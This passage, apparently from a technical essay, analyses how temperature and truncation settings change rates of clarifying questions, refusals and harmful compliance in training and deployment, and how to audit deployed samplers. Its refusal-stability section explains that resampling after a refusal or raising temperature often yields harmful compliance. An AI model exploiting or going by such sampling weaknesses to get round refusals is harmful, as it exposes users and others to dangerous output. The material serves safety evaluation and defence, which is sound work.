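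This stability has a drawback for rare behavior. At temperature 0.8, a question with a 2% probability appears in only 0.8% of rollouts. An exact importance ratio would give each occurrence a weight of about 2.5, but Pan caps the ratio at 2, as is common, so the question would still count for less than it should.

### Higher and adaptive temperatures

Raising the temperature makes the question more common in the rollouts, but it also makes nonsense more common. Suppose 100,000 useless tokens share 0.1% of the probability at the first position, and the three behaviors share the rest as before:

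| Temperature | Question | Useless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | 28% |

Raising the temperature from 1.2 to 1.5 increases the share of questions by less than one percentage point and the share of nonsense by 26 points. The useful range is narrow because a response has hundreds of tokens and one bad token can spoil it. Consistent with this, *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that accuracy rose as the rollout temperature went from 0.6 to 1.0, with no reliable gain beyond that.

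Some methods adjust the temperature during training. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely each rollout would have been at ten temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5, then favors the temperatures that make high-advantage rollouts more likely. The chosen temperature began at around 1.3 and gradually fell. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose a temperature for each token. The network learned to use higher temperatures at uncertain reasoning steps and lower ones for calculations and final answers. The learner divides its logits by the same temperatures to avoid a mismatch with the sampling distribution.

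The gains are less impressive than they look, because most of each one comes from three to five extra problems on the two smallest test sets. Dang and colleagues' method solved 63.8% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 62.1% for the best fixed temperature. On a 4B model, Zhou and colleagues' method reached 73.5%, compared with 68.4% at temperature 1. These figures are averages over several test sets of very different sizes. When Zhou and colleagues tested Dang and colleagues' method on a 1.7B model, it did slightly worse than a fixed temperature of 1.2.

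Studies also disagree on how to schedule temperature. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trained coding models, got better results by starting at a low temperature and raising it in stages, whereas Dang and colleagues' method learned the opposite schedule. The paper also found that changing the temperature continuously could destabilize training.

Sampling a clarifying question may require extra randomness only at the start of a response. In the example, raising the temperature to 1.2 for the first token alone would give the same 3.5% rate of questions while risking nonsense at only one position. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) also focuses on the first token, but to diversify rollouts in general.

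The closest measurement of safe behavior comes from ordinary generation rather than reinforcement learning. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled responses from Qwen2.5 7B to harmful requests that it refused under greedy decoding. Between temperatures 1 and 2, coherent responses that didn't refuse rose from 4.3% to 6.2% of responses, while refusals with a standard opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%. Much of that fall occurred because the model worded its refusals differently. If rollouts change similarly, a reward that detects refusals by their opening words will miss many of them at high temperatures.

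### A configuration check

Before a long run, a developer can check the settings in five steps:

1. Log the temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p that the sampler actually uses, including values inherited from the model's files.
2. On a set of ambiguous prompts, count how often truncation removes every token that could begin a clarifying question. If it usually does, loosen or turn off truncation for those prompts.
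3. Give the sampler and learner the same weights and compare their log-probabilities for the same tokens. They should agree except for rounding. The sampler has to report values from after temperature and truncation, whereas vLLM, a widely used sampling program, reports the values from before by default.
4. From one checkpoint, run five updates with every advantage set to +1, then five from the same checkpoint with every advantage set to −1. The final entropies should nearly match. In the 2B experiments, they differed by about 0.16 nats with truncation and 0.002 without it.
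5. During training, log the net advantage and measure the rate of questions at temperature one without truncation. The rate in the rollouts can rise or fall just because the sampler's settings changed.

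## Setting temperature and truncation in deployment

The model no longer learns in deployment, so the sampler's settings can't change its policy, but they can change how often users see a clarifying question, a refusal or a harmful response. The experiments on these settings measured refusals, accuracy and general variety but not clarifying questions, so the rates for clarifying questions below are calculated.

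### A choice among three tokens

Suppose the first token decides whether the policy answers "Who played Annie?" outright, hedges or asks which film the user means. Temperature raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$:

$$\frac{\pi_T(u)}{\pi_T(v)} = \left(\frac{\pi(u)}{\pi(v)}\right)^{1/T}$$

At temperature 1, the direct answer is 45 times as likely as the question. At 0.5 it is $45^2$, or 2,025, times as likely.

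| Sampler | Direct answer | Hedge | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 96.5% | 3.0% | 0.42% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 82.7% | 12.9% | 4.4% |
| Top-p 0.95, top-k 2 or min-p 0.05 | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0 |
| Top-k 20 | 90% | 8% | 2% |

Top-p 0.95 removes the question, as it did during training, and so does min-p 0.05, whose cutoff is 5% of 0.9, or 0.045.

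Ordinary default settings can make the question much rarer or remove it entirely. La Rosa lists a default temperature of 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, at which the question's rate would be 0.17%. Mistral suggests 0.15 for its instruction-tuned models, which would lower the rate to about one in 100 billion. llama.cpp, which many people use to run open models, defaults to top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. Either the top-p or the min-p setting alone would remove the question.

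The order in which a sampler applies temperature and truncation can also matter. With temperature 1.3 and min-p 0.05, applying temperature first keeps the question, because its probability rises to 5.3% of the top token's, while truncating first removes it.

### Behaviors with several openings

Now split the question's 2% evenly among ten first tokens, such as "Which," "Do" and "Are." The behavior rate at temperature 1 is the same, but the rates at other temperatures change:

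| Temperature | One opening | Ten openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 0.7 | 0.42% | 0.16% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.3 | 4.4% | 7.3% |

If a 2% probability is split evenly across ten openings, each starts at 0.2%, so a low temperature suppresses it more, and a high temperature raises it more, than a single opening at 2%. Min-p 0.02 would keep the single opening but remove all ten at 0.2%, while top-k 5 would keep three of the ten.

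Splitting the direct answers among many openings can make hedging more common at low temperatures. Suppose thirty direct openings share the 90%, at 3% each, while the hedge still has one opening at 8%. The hedge's opening is now the most probable token, so greedy decoding always hedges, even though the policy answers directly 90% of the time. At temperature 0.5, hedges rise from 8% to 19%. Lowering the temperature favors the most probable token at each step, which may not belong to the most probable behavior.

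A question can also begin with a token shared with other responses. If 20% of responses start with "It" and 10% of those continue with "depends on which film," the question's overall rate is again 2%. But both top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05 could keep it, since neither step is improbable enough to remove. An operator therefore can't predict a setting's effect from the behavior rate alone.

Refusals, by contrast, tend to benefit from low temperatures and truncation, because models word them so uniformly. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Qwen2.5 7B refused 91 harmful requests under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I." These settings usually favor a behavior with one common opening over a behavior with many.

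### Harmful responses in the tail

The same arithmetic applies when the rare behavior is harmful. Suppose that, on a harmful request, two refusal openings have probabilities of 90% and 8%, and an opening that leads to compliance has 2%. Temperature 0.7 cuts the probability of harmful compliance to 0.42%, and top-p 0.95 removes it. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful response falls from 87% at temperature 1 to 34% at 0.7.

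An operator who lowers the temperature to suppress rare compliance with harmful requests therefore also suppresses rare clarifying questions, by the same factor in this example. Raising the temperature to get more questions also brings back the harmful responses.

A lower temperature isn't always safer. If a model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time at temperature 1 and refuses otherwise, temperature 0.5 raises compliance to 69%, and greedy decoding makes it comply every time. Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely response more consistently, even on prompts where that response is wrong.

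### How stable refusals are

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured this consistency by giving 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1 and no truncation. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

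Many of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with a changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. That is still a high rate for a safety test that draws one response per request.

Some changes came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen2.5 7B gave identical text with all five seeds at temperature 0, yet the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them. For Llama, this happened on only one of 643 such requests. At least nine of Qwen's 81 changes at temperature 0 were therefore judge noise. If the rate of nine in 154 held for all 876 requests, noise alone would produce about 51 changes, though requests that draw identical responses may not be typical. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise. The rest of the instability at temperature 0 likely comes from rounding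 differences on the GPUs, which can change the most probable token when two are nearly tied.

Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. On 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Models complied with 46% of the copyright requests, and it is debatable whether some of those requests are harmful. The instability was therefore concentrated where the right behavior is least clear, which makes the overall figure less alarming.

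Surprisingly, full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that incoherent text may explain this, since it can't help anyone do harm. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a clearer case with OLMo 3 7B at top-p 0.9. Unsafe answers on one test rose from 3.0% at temperature 0.7 to 8.3% at 1.3, then fell to 5.7% at 1.6. On SORRY-Bench, compliance fell to zero at 1.6 because the output had become incoherent.

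But La Rosa tested the same four models, with thinking off, and all of them kept most of their accuracy at temperature 1. Even Llama 3.1 8B, the most affected, lost only about eight points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. This makes incoherence a less convincing explanation for Larsen's result. The 60/40 example suggests another possible explanation. A higher temperature makes refusal more common on requests where the model usually complies.

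Instability also helps attackers, who can ask again after a refusal. Among the 454 combinations of model and request that produced any full compliance, the median expected number of attempts needed for full compliance was two. This figure covers the easier cases, because it includes only combinations in which the model complied at least once in 20 tries. A request with a compliance rate of one in 1,000 would usually be left out.

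### Keeping refusals at high temperatures

Most evidence suggests that harmful responses become more common as temperature rises, at least until the text becomes incoherent. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found a sharp increase at temperatures above 0.8 on WildJailbreak, a set of requests designed to get around refusals. Higher top-p and top-k values had milder effects.

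*Refusal-Gated Decoding* took requests that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new responses at temperature 2, using truncation to keep the text coherent. On average, 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals. With ten samples per request, though, 14.5% to 38.2% of the requests got at least one coherent response that didn't refuse.

The paper's remedy lets the operator keep the high temperature for other prompts:

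1. The program starts a greedy response and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings.
2. If the response matches a refusal opening, the program finishes it and returns it.
3. Otherwise, the program discards the greedy text and samples a new response at the high temperature.

This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3%. The median response time for prompts the models didn't refuse grew by only 2% to 4%, because most greedy responses stop matching the list after a few tokens.

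The method also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests, and it can't add a refusal where greedy decoding complies. For the same reason, it wouldn't help preserve a clarifying question that the model asks 2% of the time, which greedy decoding never produces in the three-token example.

### When truncation improves accuracy

Operators truncate mainly to prevent gibberish. La Rosa tested whether truncation also improves accuracy at ordinary temperatures, using grade-school math problems and the harder MMLU-Pro. Without truncation, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of six of the 13 models by 17 to 38 percentage points, while the other seven lost at most ten. The six models more often ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, but they didn't give more wrong answers.

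None of the four truncation methods clearly improved accuracy at temperature 0.7 or 1.0 on the six stable models that La Rosa tested with truncation, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. At 1.3, every method helped the fragile models, and the best one always brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

For a stable model at temperature 1, top-p or min-p truncation that removes the clarifying question may not improve accuracy. Each test used only 50 questions, so gains of up to nine points remain possible. La Rosa also didn't test open-ended writing, which truncation was originally meant to improve. An operator can check whether a model is fragile without an answer key by comparing how many responses hit the length limit at temperatures 0.7 and 1.3.

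Newer methods try to separate the two controls, so that temperature changes the variety among good tokens without letting in bad ones. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, sort the logits from highest to lowest and look for a cliff, the position $i$ with the largest value of

$$w_i = \frac{z_i - z_{i+1}}{i\,(z_1 - z_{|V|})}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The sampler keeps the tokens above the cliff. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, which cancels out, so the sampler keeps the same tokens at any temperature. On math, this preserved accuracy at temperatures where top-p and min-p collapsed.

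That stability could keep the question from ever being sampled. In the running example, the gap between the answer's logit and the hedge's is 2.42. The gap between the hedge's and the question's is 1.39, which counts for half as much because it comes second. If a fourth token has a probability of 0.1% and the rest tail off gradually, the cliff comes right after the answer. The sampler then always answers outright, and raising the temperature can't bring back the hedge or the question. The method correctly identifies the answer as by far the most likely option, but it doesn't measure whether the less likely options are noise or useful alternatives.

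### Asking for several responses at once

Changing the prompt can also recover variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that much of the variety disappears because of *typicality bias*, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. They model the reward that comes from human preferences as

$$R(y) = u(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus noise, where $u$ is the response's true quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the best policy under a reverse KL penalty gives

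$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\left(\frac{u(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among responses of the same true quality, the bias works like a temperature of $1/(1+\alpha/\beta)$ built into the weights. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, that temperature is 0.5. If we treat each behavior in the running example as a single response, the probability of the question would then fall from 2% to 0.05% before the operator chose any settings.

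To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters tended to rate the response with the higher probability under a base model as more helpful, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show how much the bias sharpens a policy, because the estimates use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

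Their own results also suggest that preference data can't be the whole explanation. On a poetry task, a diversity score for the Tülu 3 70B models fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the drop came before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Olmo 3 Think models.

Verbalized Sampling asks the model for several responses, for example five, with a probability for each. The idea is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a distribution gives something closer to the range of jokes in its pretraining data. In creative writing, the method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompts did. On the Tülu poetry task, it kept the diversity score at around 30% after DPO.

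The stated probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a list of all the answers worked about as well. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models failed to sample from requested distributions at every temperature, top-p and top-k setting tested. An instruction to "ask a clarifying question 30% of the time" is therefore unlikely to produce that rate.

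More variety probably does not mean more safe behavior. Zhang and colleagues tested six models on 353 harmful requests and found a refusal rate of 98.2% with ordinary prompts and 97.5% with Verbalized Sampling. The difference is smaller than the variation between models, which suggests that refusals mostly survived. But the models already refused about 98% of the time, so there was little refusal behavior to restore, and the study did not measure clarifying questions.

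A varied set of responses to "Who played Annie?" might name the actresses from all three films. If the program picks one response at random, the user still gets a guess. The variety helps only if the program shows the user all three names, or asks which film they mean when the responses disagree.

### Recovering alternatives from earlier layers

Reinforcement learning can make a policy so confident that raising the temperature no longer helps. In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.6 helped older reasoning models solve more problems within several attempts, but did little for newer ones and sometimes hurt. They didn't report temperatures above 0.6 because the output could deteriorate or repeat endlessly. Similarly, Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that variety in open-ended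 writing stays low even at high temperatures, and that the markers in chat templates contribute to the lack of variety.

Tan and colleagues found that a language model's earlier layers give more spread-out token probabilities than its last layer. Their method, latent exploration decoding, reads a provisional distribution from each of the last several layers and keeps only the tokens that are most probable at the final layer. It then adds in the earlier layers' probabilities one layer at a time, rescales after each step, and chooses the combination with the highest entropy. The sampler uses this combination when the final layer's probabilities are spread out and otherwise samples normally.

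Suppose the final layer gives the three behaviors probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the layer before it gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Averaging the two gives 70%, 19% and 11%, so the question becomes more than five times as likely. Harmful compliance would also rise from 2% to 11% if it were the third behavior, because the method selects for entropy regardless of what the tokens lead to.

Across math, science and coding tests, the method raised accuracy only slightly, by an average of 0.61 percentage points on a single attempt and 1.03 points within 16 attempts. It changes sampling only while the model is reasoning, not in the final response. It could lead the model to consider another film in its reasoning, but it wouldn't directly change whether the model answers or asks. Like Verbalized Sampling, it has been shown to restore variety but not safe behavior.

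### Choosing the settings

The best temperature depends on whether the behavior the developer wants is already the most common one. If a model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time, a lower temperature or truncation will usually make the remaining failures rarer. If it asks a useful clarifying question 2% of the time, the same settings will make the question rarer.

Adjusting the sampler is a poor remedy for the second problem. In the example, even a temperature of 1.3 raises the rate only to 4.4%, and it adds harmful responses and gibberish. Training the model to ask on most ambiguous prompts works better, because lowering the temperature then makes asking more common. If a model asks 70% of the time and otherwise answers outright, temperature 0.5 raises the rate of asking to 84%.

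Until the model has that training, a reasonable starting point is temperature 1 with no truncation or a loose top-k, if the model stays coherent. If it doesn't, the operator can compare a slightly lower temperature with a looser cutoff and keep whichever removes fewer of the model's questions. Refusal-gated decoding can protect the refusals in the meantime. An operator could also turn off truncation for only the first few tokens, where many questions begin, although harmful responses also begin there.

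### Testing with the deployed sampler

A safety test measures the deployed product only if it uses the same sampling settings. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) ran open models with their developers' recommended settings but used greedy decoding for closed models that had no recommendations. Greedy decoding makes the results easier to repeat, but a closed model that complied with a harmful request 2% of the time at its default temperature could appear to refuse it every time. Comparisons between the open and closed models also partly reflect the difference in decoding settings.

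The size of the error varies by task, so an auditor can't apply one correction to every behavior. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a program that calculates bounds on the probability of a forbidden response instead of counting samples. In tests of Qwen3 4B on 300 prompts per task, it classified 52 prompts as risky for toxicity at temperature 1, 44 or 45 at temperatures of 0.75 and below, and 31 under greedy decoding. For insecure code, the count stayed between 98 and 106 at every setting except greedy decoding, where it was 85.

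The test should therefore copy the whole deployed configuration, including the order in which temperature and truncation are applied and any defaults in the serving software. The auditor should repeat the test whenever any part of this configuration changes, even if the weights stay the same. This test supplements the measurement at temperature 1 without truncation described earlier.

Outside auditors may have to check that a provider uses its stated settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) found that its statistical test could detect changes in temperature and top-p from a model's responses, more reliably than two alternatives. If customers can choose their own settings, the auditor has to test the range the provider allows, because the setting that produces the fewest clarifying questions may not be the one that produces the most harmful responses.
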